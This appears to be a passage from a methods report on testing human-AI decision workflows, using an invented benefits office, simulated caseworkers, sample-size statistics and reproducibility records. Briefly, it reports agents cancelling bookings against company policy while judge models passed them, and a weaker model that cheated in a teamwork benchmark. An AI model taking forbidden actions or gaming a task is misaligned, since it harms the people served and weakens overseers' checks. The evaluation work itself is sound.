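Simulated users can give the right average success rate and still be wrong at particular difficulty levels. Seshadri and colleagues compared them with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs (zero to five). The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. With American speakers of Standard American English, the average was almost the same (50.6%), but the success rates at each level differed from the simulated ones by an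 average of 11.7 percentage points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the average difference was 20.3 points.

Some of the mismatch at each level probably comes from how the tasks were grouped. If the agent has a 20% chance of success on a task, it will fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). The task is then placed in the hardest group, where real users appear to do surprisingly well. The grouping can't explain the difference between the dialect groups, who drew their tasks from the same 18.

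In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman studied a task closer to the office's, because users had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. They collected 7,336 conversations in which people used GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B to help answer 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test of language models. They also built a simulated user that was given the same questions, wrote a first message and, after each reply, either chose an answer or continued the conversation. They trained a version of this simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well three methods predicted which questions real users would get right, measured by correlation (1 is perfect).

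| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user predicted real results less well than the AI's own score did, so adding it made the test worse. It couldn't reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated their accuracy. Training helped, but its accuracy predictions for each question were still off by 15 to 17 points on average, and for Llama the gain over the AI's own score was small.

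### Rankings

A simulation that inflated every system's score equally would still identify the better system. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could check whether inflation is equal across systems, because their human participants all used one agent.

*AutoSim* (2026) ranks twelve search systems by the satisfaction of simulated users and compares the result with NIST's ranking of the same systems. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66, meaning that the two rankings put about five in six pairs of systems in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, τ was only 0.33 on data from 2023 but 0.87 on data from 2024. This suggests that simulated users can identify a clearly worse system but are unreliable for choosing between two good ones. NIST's ranking also does not record what live users preferred.

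Other results also look encouraging but have similar limits. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), results from simulated and human studies of AI interviewers correlated strongly, at 0.74 or higher, on 10 of 12 measures, though simulation was less reliable for people's subjective experience. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulation scores corresponded with 45 people's rankings of three assistants, but even a perfect match between two rankings of three assistants would occur by chance one time in six.

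Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play people who wanted help with a mathematics problem or a document. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o received a detailed profile of each user, including their knowledge and writing habits. But the profiles came from the real users' conversations, so the simulation relied on the human study it was supposed to replace. The correlations were also calculated across 27 combinations of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. A simulator may therefore achieve a high correlation by giving lower ratings on hard problems, even if it doesn't identify which assistant is better.

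Using several simulators doesn't solve the problem. *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that models may agree because they share an error, although comparing two groups may cancel part of it. Cancellation would probably work if the office compared two AI models on the same screen, but probably not if it tested a screen that highlights the document the AI overlooked. A simulated caseworker that processes every page anyway gains little from the highlighting, whereas a tired person might gain a lot.

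### Kinds of error

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, matched for difficulty. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones, because people misunderstood instructions or followed only some of them. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and overlook customers' mistakes, which caused more of the real failures.

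Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. Real customers often began with little information, wrote short messages and complained when things went wrong. Simulated ones tended to provide everything at the start and stay polite. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

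Some simulated users also fail to follow their instructions. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), they may reveal facts they should withhold, make up others or stop too early, and these errors may not change the agent's score. Testers can find the errors by checking transcripts against the instructions, but a simulated user that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a person.

Telling a simulator to behave more realistically does not reliably make it more like a person. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a simulator's instructions. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from the human ones. Newer models can still be distinguished from people. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.5 each played the user,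 and a judge model could tell their conversations from real ones 92% to 99% of the time.

None of these studies simulated professionals who review an AI's recommendations all day. Simulated caseworkers might be more careful than real ones because they don't get tired, or they might miss the same payslip as the AI because they run on a similar model.

### When substitution is valid

A simulation's match with human results in past studies is weak evidence that it will be right about a new study. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison based on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. An office that compared two screens with simulated participants might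 often find an improvement that didn't exist.

Hullman and colleagues draw on econometric work to set out two conditions for safely using simulated answers in place of human ones. One is that the model has not trained on any of the scenarios to which the researchers want to generalise. If it has, its success on the tested cases may come from memory. The office can meet this condition more easily than someone who reuses published experiments, because its claim files are private.

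The other condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones doesn't change the averages used in the estimate. High accuracy on individual answers doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining errors may be concentrated in the cases that affect those averages most. Suppose the office's AI wrongly recommends denying 50 of 1,000 eligible claims. Real caseworkers catch 25 of these errors, while simulated ones catch the same 25 and another 20. If they decide all the other claims identically, simulated and real caseworkers agree on 98% of claims. But the simulated caseworkers catch 90% of the AI's errors, while the real ones catch 50%. If both also wrongly deny five claims that the AI recommended approving, the simulation gives a wrongful denial rate of 1%, when the true rate is 3%.

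To check the second condition, researchers need human data for the same kind of decision. Hullman and colleagues therefore prefer *statistical calibration*, which uses a human sample to correct a larger simulated one. The simplest version is

corrected rate = S_large + (H_shared − S_shared)

where S_large is the simulated rate on many cases, and H_shared and S_shared are the human and simulated rates on a smaller set that both handle. If simulated caseworkers catch 90% of 1,000 errors, and on 100 others they catch 88% while real caseworkers catch 70%, the corrected catch rate is 90% − 18%, or 72%.

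The correction still depends on those 100 human decisions. If real and simulated caseworkers miss unrelated errors, adding the simulation raises the standard error (the typical size of the random error) from 4.6 points with the human decisions alone to about 5.7. The simulation improves the estimate's precision only when the correlation between real and simulated catches is above roughly 0.4.

### Disagreement among automatic scorers

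Even with a perfect simulated user, a benchmark would need a reliable scorer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer service conversations on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and scored each in several ways. One was the benchmark's own check, which compares the final database with the correct one. In another, a language model read the transcript and returned pass or fail. The judge model was consistent, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it was measuring something different from the benchmark, with which it agreed on only 56.2% of conversations.

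The difference was most serious where the agent did something forbidden, such as cancelling a booking against company policy. Human annotators confirmed 11 such cases, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document. With it, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. But the rule used the benchmark's answer key, which a live service doesn't have.

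Answer keys have problems too. In the human conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that the benchmark marked as failures. Some of them may have been pleased with an outcome that broke the rules, so their ratings don't show whether the benchmark was wrong. The benefits office can score each grant or denial automatically, because its adjudicators have established the correct answers. Checking whether a document supports the stated reason for a denial is harder to automate, so people should check at least a sample of any judge model's verdicts.

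### AI agents as teammates

Some tests replace the whole team with software. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) introduce the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. A model works in a team of two to five on tasks drawn from accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. The researchers published 160 tasks and kept 80 secret to detect models tuned to the public ones. In each task, one teammate follows a fixed script and causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact. Any other teammates are language models.

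Each model does every task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, then with the difficult teammate. Only tasks the model solves alone count towards its score, so a failure reflects its teamwork rather than a lack of ability. The best score was 82.2 out of 100, and models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points. When leading models took over work in which a weaker model had cheated, their pass rate fell from 97% to 81%.

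The office could likewise measure deference to the AI only on claims that caseworkers had first decided correctly. In the earlier example, the AI made wrong recommendations on 170 such claims, and caseworkers gave in to 10 of them, or 6%. The catch-rate requirement should still cover all 200 wrong recommendations, because claimants lose their benefit whether or not the caseworker was right at first.

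But the benchmark can't measure human reliance, since no person makes a decision in it. The office needs to know whether caseworkers accept bad recommendations, and the benchmark tests whether a model gives in to a bad teammate. The scripted teammate changes course when judge models classify the tested model's message as a suitable response. A caseworker with thirty claims waiting may not read the message at all. A high score is a reason to expect the AI to raise problems, but it doesn't show whether anyone will act on its warnings.

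### Three tiers and a calibration test

Kulveit and colleagues give simulation a limited role in a three-tier testing scheme. The first tier tests the model alone to screen for basic capability. The second uses surrogate teams, in which AI plays the people, so that developers can quickly try out ways of working together. The third uses real participants, and is for systems close to deployment or for establishing how well teams perform in a new field. They do not accept surrogates as a substitute for real participants, because current language models probably underrepresent fatigue, cognitive biases, emotional states and the variety of real users.

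Before using simulated caseworkers, even for screening, the office should calibrate them against real ones. It could divide its past claims, including those with seeded errors, into two sets. One group of caseworkers would decide the first set, and the office would adjust the simulator's instructions until it produced similar results. With the instructions then fixed, a different group would decide the second set under normal working conditions, and the simulated caseworkers would decide the same claims with the same recommendations. The office should judge the simulator only on the second set, because it fitted the instructions to the first.

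The office would compare catch rates, override rates and the types of error each group missed. People should do at least some of the classification. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses language models both to simulate users and to label reactions, so a blind spot in the models could affect both sides of the comparison.

The office must decide before the comparison how much disagreement would rule simulation out. Suppose it allows a gap of 5 points in the overall catch rate and 10 points for any type of error, and gets these results for the three error types from the earlier example:

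| | Share of errors now | Share with a new model | Real caseworkers catch | Simulated caseworkers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads an income figure | 60% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Overlooks a document | 30% | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| Applies the wrong rule | 10% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| **Overall now** | | | 81% | 81% |
| **Overall with the new model** | | | 64% | 79% |

Simulated and real caseworkers have the same overall catch rate today, but the 45-point gap between them on wrongly applied rules disqualifies simulation. The last row shows why this limit matters. If the office switched to a model that applied the wrong rule more often, simulation would predict a catch rate of 79%, while real caseworkers would catch 64%, which is below the 70% floor.

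A small human sample may miss a gap of this kind, so finding no significant difference is not enough. The office should use simulated caseworkers for screening only if the data show, with a stated level of confidence, that each gap is within its limit. If it can't recruit enough caseworkers to show this, it should rule out simulation.

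## How many people and cases does a verdict need?

In the benefits office's invented test, caseworkers wrongly denied 59 of 4,000 eligible claims, or about 1.5%. This is below the 2% ceiling, but other claims and other caseworkers would have produced a different figure. The office may therefore admit a workflow whose true rate of wrongful denial is above 2%, or reject one whose true rate is below it. If it wrongly admits a workflow, claimants lose income. Wrongly rejecting one can also hurt them if a worse practice stays in place, but the office can correct that error by running a larger test.

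### Why the observed rate is not enough

Suppose the office tests only 200 eligible claims and passes any workflow that wrongly denies at most four of them (2%). A workflow that wrongly denies 2.5% of eligible claims in the long run would still pass about 44% of the time by chance.

To limit this risk, the office can require the 95% upper confidence bound, rather than the observed rate, to be below 2%. This bound is the true rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. Under this rule, a workflow whose true rate is 2% or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing.

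A test needs the fewest claims to pass when it finds no wrongful denials. If the true rate of wrongful denials is 2%, the chance of finding none in *n* independent claims is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 149 claims. A single wrongful denial raises the minimum to 236 claims.

However, most acceptable workflows would fail such a small test. With the office's usual figures, where caseworkers catch 80% of the AI's errors, the true rate is 1.475%, and the chance of getting through 149 claims without a wrongful denial is only 11%. The number of claims needed for a better chance is roughly

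n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the ceiling and p₁ the true rate. For a 5% risk of false admission, z_α is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of passing (the test's *power*), z_β is 0.84. The result is about 4,000 claims. With that many, the office can accept up to 65 wrongful denials. The 59 in the example pass, with an upper bound of about 1.8%. Seventy would fail, although 70 out of 4,000 is only 1.75%.

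The test has to be this large because the true rate is only about half a percentage point below the ceiling. If the true rate were 1%, about 1,000 claims would be enough, and if it were 1.75%, the office would need about 18,600. The office has to guess the true rate beforehand, perhaps from a pilot. If the pilot suggests that the workflow only just meets the ceiling, improving it may well be cheaper than proving that it passes.

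The 5% risk is a convention. For new findings about the effects of AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, partly because early results set precedents in a young field. The recommendation isn't about pass rules, but an office that wanted to reduce its risk of false admission to 0.5% would need about 7,700 claims instead of 4,000.

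### Why the catch rate is cheaper to test

Testing the 70% floor for the catch rate takes far fewer cases because the assumed true rate, 80%, is ten percentage points above it. By the same formula, the office would need 119 seeded errors for an 80% chance of passing, and caseworkers would have to catch at least 92 of them (77%) to pass. Without seeding, the office would need about 2,380 eligible claims to find 119 errors.

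If the office seeds errors, it has to assume that caseworkers catch them as often as they catch the AI's own errors at their normal frequency. Passing the floor test also can't replace the ceiling test, because wrongful denials depend on overrides too.

It makes sense to run the seeded test first and cancel the larger one if caseworkers fail. If they pass, the larger test can check the floor again without the extra assumption, because it will contain about 200 of the AI's real errors.

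### Many claims per caseworker

All these numbers assume that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same person are not. If one caseworker habitably skips the last pages of a file, the habit affects all 40 of their claims. Statisticians describe this with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which here is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between caseworkers. If each caseworker decides *m* claims, the office has to multiply its sample by the *design effect*:

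1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If each caseworker handles 40 claims and the ICC is 0.02, the design effect is 1.78, which raises the number of claims needed from 4,000 to about 7,100. Even this small ICC means that caseworkers' individual rates of wrongful denial vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points around an average of 1.5%. The ICC here is illustrative, and the office would have to estimate its own from a pilot.

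| Eligible claims per caseworker | Design effect | Claims needed | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 4,720 | 472 |
| 40 | 1.78 | 7,120 | 178 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 19,920 | 100 |

The required number of caseworkers never falls below 80 (4,000 × 0.02), however many claims each person decides, because more decisions from the same people don't show how other people would do.

Most existing trials are of a similar size or smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how access to a language model affects human performance. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 caseworkers, the office would need each to decide about 131 eligible claims, or nearly 22 hours of work at ten minutes a claim.

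Some researchers would give up on statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol with volunteers and concluded that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than test whether it has an effect. Its reason is that nobody currently uses these studies to make a single go/no-go decision. The benefits office does have to make one, but it could still use a small descriptive study to find out why caseworkers miss errors before the full test takes more than a thousand hours of their time.

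### Many caseworkers per claim

Besides caseworkers' time, the office needs several adjudicators to establish the right answer to every claim. It could reduce the adjudicators' work by giving the same claims to many caseworkers, but this creates another kind of dependence, between decisions on the same claim. If 40 caseworkers all decide the same 100 claims, the office has 4,000 decisions, but one confusing claim that everyone wrongly denies adds a percentage point to the rate of wrongful denial.

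The design effect then needs another term. If *r* caseworkers decide each claim, it becomes

1 + (m − 1)ICC_caseworker + (r − 1)ICC_claim

If the ICC for claims is 0.1, also an illustrative figure, the design effect for the 40 caseworkers is 6.88, and their 4,000 decisions are equivalent to about 580 independent ones. A little overlap does much less harm. The table shows what the office needs for the same 80% chance of passing, with 40 claims per caseworker.

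| Caseworkers per claim | Claims to adjudicate | Decisions | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,120 | 7,120 | 178 |
| 2 | 3,760 | 7,520 | 188 |
| 4 | 2,080 | 8,320 | 208 |
| 10 | 1,072 | 10,720 | 268 |

Giving each claim to two caseworkers nearly halves the adjudicators' work and requires only ten more caseworkers.

### What radiologists do

Radiology has a standard design for this situation, the *multi-reader, multi-case* study. Several radiologists ("readers") interpret many patients' scans, usually with each of the techniques under comparison, and the analysis can treat both readers and cases as random samples from larger populations. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe software for planning such studies. It uses the model

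θ_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

where θ_ij is the measured accuracy of reader j with technique i. The average accuracy is μ, the effect of the technique is τ_i, and R_j is how far reader j is above or below average. The term (τR)_ij allows a technique to help some readers more than others, and ε_ij is the remaining error. Because the readers interpret the same scans, the model lets their errors be correlated.

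Hillis and Schartz use the example of a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta with two kinds of MRI. They ask how many cases a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five readers, the number of cases needed depends on which readers and cases the conclusion should cover.

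| Analysis | Cases needed | The conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases random | 213 | Similar radiologists and similar patients |
| Readers fixed, cases random | 126 | These five radiologists and similar patients |
| Readers random, cases fixed | 166 | Similar radiologists and these patients |

When readers and cases are both treated as random, 170 cases are enough with six readers, but even 2,000 are too few with three, because extra cases can't show how much a technique's benefit varies from reader to reader. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about radiologists in general. Many studies have no more than four. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* reviewed 79 studies of observer agreement and found a median of four observers and 47 patients. Only ten justified their sample size.

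The benefits office needs many more people than a radiology study because it has to confirm that a rare event is slightly rarer than a fixed limit. A radiologist's confidence rating of a scan also carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome that is almost always the same.

The choice between fixed and random readers matters most to a small office. If it has only 30 caseworkers and tests all of them, it can treat them as fixed and avoid most of the uncertainty added by differences between them. The verdict then applies only to those 30 people, so it covers less of the staff as they leave and are replaced. For the same reason, an AI supplier that wants to sell to other offices should treat caseworkers as random.

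### Random assignment and carry-over

The office needs only one group of caseworkers to test the 2% ceiling, but to find out whether the AI helps, it also has to assign some caseworkers to work without it. If caseworkers wrongly deny 4% of eligible claims without the AI and 1.475% with it, about 650 claims in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before any allowance for clustering. This comparison needs fewer claims than the ceiling test because the difference to detect is much larger.

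*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and familiarity with AI, then randomising within groups of similar people. With fewer than 500 participants, it advises doing this in blocks, small batches that researchers divide between the arms in a set ratio, so that one arm doesn't end up with most of the experts by chance. Both arms should have the same interface except for the AI's help. The main analysis should keep people in their assigned arm even if they didn't follow the instructions, because those who ignore the AI may differ from those who use it.

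People in different arms can also influence each other. A caseworker with the AI may tell a colleague without it which documents to check, which improves the colleague's decisions and makes the AI look less useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, notes that participants without AI may also use commercial tools after hours or get AI-generated answers from an ordinary search engine. Randomising whole teams can reduce the sharing of tips between arms, but it makes the clusters larger. With ten caseworkers in a team and 40 claims each, even an ICC of 0.005 gives a design effect of about 3.

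In a *crossover* design, each caseworker works both with and without the AI, in random order. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out and a study can need far fewer people. In Hillis and Schartz's example, a study in which eight radiologists use both techniques on 134 cases has the same statistical power as one in which 20 radiologists use only one technique each on 135 cases.

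The drawback is *carry-over*, in which the first period affects the second. Radiologists may remember a scan, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that researchers often leave at least a month between readings of the same case. The benefits office could avoid this problem by using different claims in each period, but caseworkers might still keep habits they learned from the AI, even after a month's break. Suppose caseworkers wrongly deny 4% of eligible claims before using the AI and 1.5% while using it. Having learned what to look for, they then deny only 3% without it. Half of the unaided decisions come from people who have already used the AI, so the unaided rate averages 3.5%, and the crossover shows a benefit of 2 percentage points instead of 2.5. If caseworkers instead lose the habit of checking files themselves, they make more errors without the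 AI, and the crossover overstates its benefit.

The office can look for carry-over by comparing unaided caseworkers who have already used the AI with those who have not. Because this compares different people, it is less precise than the crossover and may miss a real effect. When the AI is likely to teach people something or let their skills fade, separate groups are safer, even though they require more people.

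If the office wants the AI only to save time, it may be satisfied with no more wrongful denials than it has now. The office should then set a margin, such as half a percentage point, and test whether the new workflow is worse by less than that, because here too, finding no significant difference is not enough. Hillis and Schartz's software can also plan such *non-inferiority* tests.

### Passing every requirement

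The office has a separate test for each of its three requirements and admits a workflow only if it passes all three. It therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. An unacceptable workflow breaches at least one requirement and has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement, and having to pass two more tests can't raise its chance of admission. Researchers who run many tests usually need a correction because the chance of a false positive is greater. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups, in which at least one spurious finding is to be expected.

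This protection also makes acceptable workflows more likely to fail. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an acceptable workflow, the chance of passing all three is 0.8³, or 51%. In practice the results will probably be related, because caseworkers who catch more errors also make fewer wrongful denials. The combined chance would then be higher than 51%, but no higher than 80%.

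If the tests are independent, each needs a power of about 93% for a combined chance of 80%. The ceiling test then needs about 6,000 independent claims instead of 4,000, or about 10,700 with the design effect of 1.78. The seeded test needs about 180 errors instead of 119, before adjusting for clustering. Each further requirement increases the sample sizes needed, which is a good reason to leave out any that wouldn't change the decision.

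Repeated attempts increase false admissions. A workflow exactly at the ceiling has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. An office that allows retests of an unchanged workflow should therefore pool the results or use a stricter bound.

### Subgroups

In the earlier example, 5% of eligible claimants have irregular incomes, so an ordinary sample of 4,000 eligible claims would include about 200 of theirs. If this group had its own 2% ceiling on wrongful denials, it would pass only if caseworkers wrongly denied none of the 200, since passing with one wrongful denial requires at least 236 claims. If the group's true wrongful-denial rate were 1.475%, it would pass only about 5% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the office would need 4,000 independent claims from this group alone.

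The same 200 claims would be enough for a looser limit of 5%, which would give the group about an 82% chance of passing. A moderately sized test can therefore rule out a severe problem in a small group, even when it can't confirm that the group is treated as well as everyone else.

Testing whether the AI helps one group more than another takes an even larger sample. If half of the participants are novices and half are experts, each group's effect is estimated from half the data, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. This is why the 2026 trial principles advise planning for about four times the sample. That figure assumes the difference between groups is as large as the overall effect, and a difference half that size would need about 16 times the sample.

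### Repeated runs of the model

A language model may give different recommendations for the same claim on different runs. Running it repeatedly costs little, but ten runs on each of 4,000 claims are not equivalent to 40,000 independent claims. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider set of similar questions. The distinction resembles the choice in radiology between treating cases as fixed or random. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of the latter must account for chance in which questions were selected. The office needs to know generalized accuracy because it will use the AI on future claims.

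With *n* claims and *K* runs on each, the variance of the estimated error rate is

σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nK)

where σ²_between reflects differences between claims and σ²_within reflects inconsistency on the same claim. More runs reduce only the second term. If 60% of the variation is between claims, ten runs cut the variance by 36%, and no number of runs can cut it by more than 40%.

Keller and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. For example, NIST's *New Report* compares word problems about simple tables with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models averaged about 83% on both but were more consistent from run to run on the table problems. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages,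 though they require more assumptions about the data.

The benefits office could also use a mixed model for its human test, with random effects for caseworkers and claims. But it can't rerun a caseworker the way it reruns the AI, because a person who sees a claim again may remember it. Extra AI runs can make the office's estimate of the AI's own error rate more precise, but they don't reduce the number of caseworkers it has to recruit.

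## What must be fixed and recorded so that others can repeat the test?

Suppose the invented benefits office runs the larger test, using the sample size it calculated. Its 178 caseworkers decide 40 eligible claims each and wrongly deny 105 of the 7,120 claims, or 1.5%. The upper confidence bound, adjusted for differences between caseworkers, is about 1.8%, so the workflow meets the ceiling. Someone who wants to repeat this test may have one of three aims.

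One aim is to reproduce the analysis from the same data, and for this it is fair to require an exact match. An analyst with the office's log and code should also count 105 wrongful denials and calculate a bound of 1.8%. Without the code, the analyst might treat every decision as independent and get 1.7%, so the office has to release its method along with its data.

Another aim is to get similar results from the same protocol with new caseworkers and similar claims. If only chance differs, a second test of the same size should give a rate between about 0.95% and 2.0% 19 times out of 20. The verdict is less stable. The office sized the test to give its workflow an 80% chance of passing, so about one repeat in five would fail by chance alone. People who repeat a test should compare the rates and not just the verdicts.

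The most ambitious aim is for another site to reach the same verdict with its own staff and claims. Suppose people with irregular incomes make up about 5% of the office's claimants, and its caseworkers wrongly denied 10% of their claims and 1% of claims from people with regular incomes. At a site where people with irregular incomes make up 20% of claimants, the same error rates would produce 2.8% wrongful denials overall, and the workflow would fail. Both verdicts would be correct. If the office reports each group separately, the other site can do this calculation before it pays for a test.

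People who repeat a workflow test may not get identical transcripts, because the AI's answers vary from run to run and a caseworker who words a follow-up question differently may get a different conversation from then on. The office can state its procedure and the range in which new results should fall. It can also store the AI's recommendations and show the same ones to later participants, which removes one source of variation. This works only if caseworkers can't question the AI, and it doesn't test what the AI would recommend today.

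### The frozen configuration

The *frozen configuration* is the exact version and setting of everything in the composition during the test. Software teams usually record the technical parts well, but changes to the human parts can affect the result just as much.

| Part | What the office fixes and records | A change it might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model build | Dated version identifier, randomness setting, reasoning effort | The provider gives a newer version the same name |
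| Provider route | The company that runs the model, with automatic switching turned off | A busy service sends requests to another company |
| Prompt | Full text, including hidden instructions and examples | The supplier adds a sentence about fraud |
| Tools | Each tool's version and permissions | The income calculator starts rounding up |
| Document index | List of files, date and search settings | New guidance enters the index halfway through |
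| Interface | Software build and a picture of every screen | "Deny" becomes the preselected button |
| Staff instructions | Exact wording, including claims about the AI's accuracy | A manager tells one team that the AI is almost never wrong |
| Training | Content, length, date and weeks of experience | Late recruits get a shorter session |
| Time limits | Minutes per claim, length of queue, breaks | The queue doubles in the second week |
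| Escalation rule | When to ask a supervisor, and the usual wait | The supervisor goes on leave |

For the technical rows, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers record a dated model identifier (such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the complete prompts, the limits on output length, waiting time and retries, and any random seeds. Researchers who use a model through a provider's programming interface (API) also record the API version and the date of access, because the provider may change the model's behavior without changing its name.

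Few published results come with this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 102,000 results for 5,816 models from public sources. At least one basic setting, such as the randomness setting or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Independent checks are also rare, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. These were mostly tests of models alone, which are much easier to document than tests that also involve caseworkers.

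### Why a model's name is not enough

The IBIB protocol, published in September 2026, shows how much a model's name can leave out. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB2*, define the system under test as

S = ⟨m, r, p, e, Ω, T, C, H⟩

where m is the model and its revision, r the provider's route, p the numerical precision and e the reasoning effort. Ω stands for the limits that the system showed in practice, such as the number of images per request. T is the implementation of the tools, C the required output format and H the test software. Two systems that differ in only one of these, such as the route, count as different systems, and a score for one does not carry over to the other.

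The protocol's own test has 128 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. Stenstrom and colleagues ran them on one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three providers that used the same weights and nominal precision.

| Provider | Score out of 100 | Result of a later check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.12 | Accepted 4 images per request, while the test could require 13 |
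| CoreWeave | 62.25 | Cut off output at 32,768 tokens despite advertising 262,144 |
| Name withheld | 68.27 | Met all the requirements |

Someone who saw only the model's name and its score of 26 would conclude that it was poor at office work, although DeepInfra's image limit had stopped it from attempting some of the tasks. Each provider ran the test only once, so the exact gaps may be partly due to chance. The check was complete only after the first two runs, so Stenstrom and colleagues don't present it as a rule set in advance. They also don't claim that any published benchmark has blamed a model for a provider's limit.

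Stenstrom and colleagues could not keep everything fixed on a provider's servers. Customers cannot see the inference engine (the software that runs the model), its version, the cache settings or the hardware generation, and no provider offered a random seed that would make outputs repeatable. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates the engine's effect by running five open models with different engines on the researchers' own machines. Stenstrom and colleagues cite it as evidence that the engine can change accuracy even when the weights are identical. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) warns that results are hard to reproduce if researchers don't name the software they used.

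The benefits office could avoid much of this uncertainty by hosting an open model itself. If it buys a hosted service, it should list what it could not observe and watch for changes. For example, it could send the same 200 old claims to the AI every morning of the test and count how many recommendations differ from the first day's. It would need to know how many differ by chance, and could still miss a small change.

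Passing checks before the test doesn't guarantee that a system will work properly during it. One system, built from two GLM models, passed all ten of the protocol's checks but broke the output format in 24 of its answers. In 23 of these, the system had added extra prose around a valid answer, and a more tolerant program could have read that answer. The protocol also doesn't cover people, so the office would have to add the lower half of its own table to the definition.

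### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what goes wrong in trials of people using AI. They group the answers into nine problems across four stages and list nine remedies, most of which appear here.

| Stage | Problems | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tasks are unrealistic or cover only some ways of doing the work. Ordinary software now contains AI, so it is unclear what a control group may use. | Shared task libraries, standard comparison conditions |
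| Recruitment | The right people are expensive or impossible to recruit. Skill with AI varies and keeps changing. | Studies of phased roll-outs to real users, tests of AI skill, introductory training |
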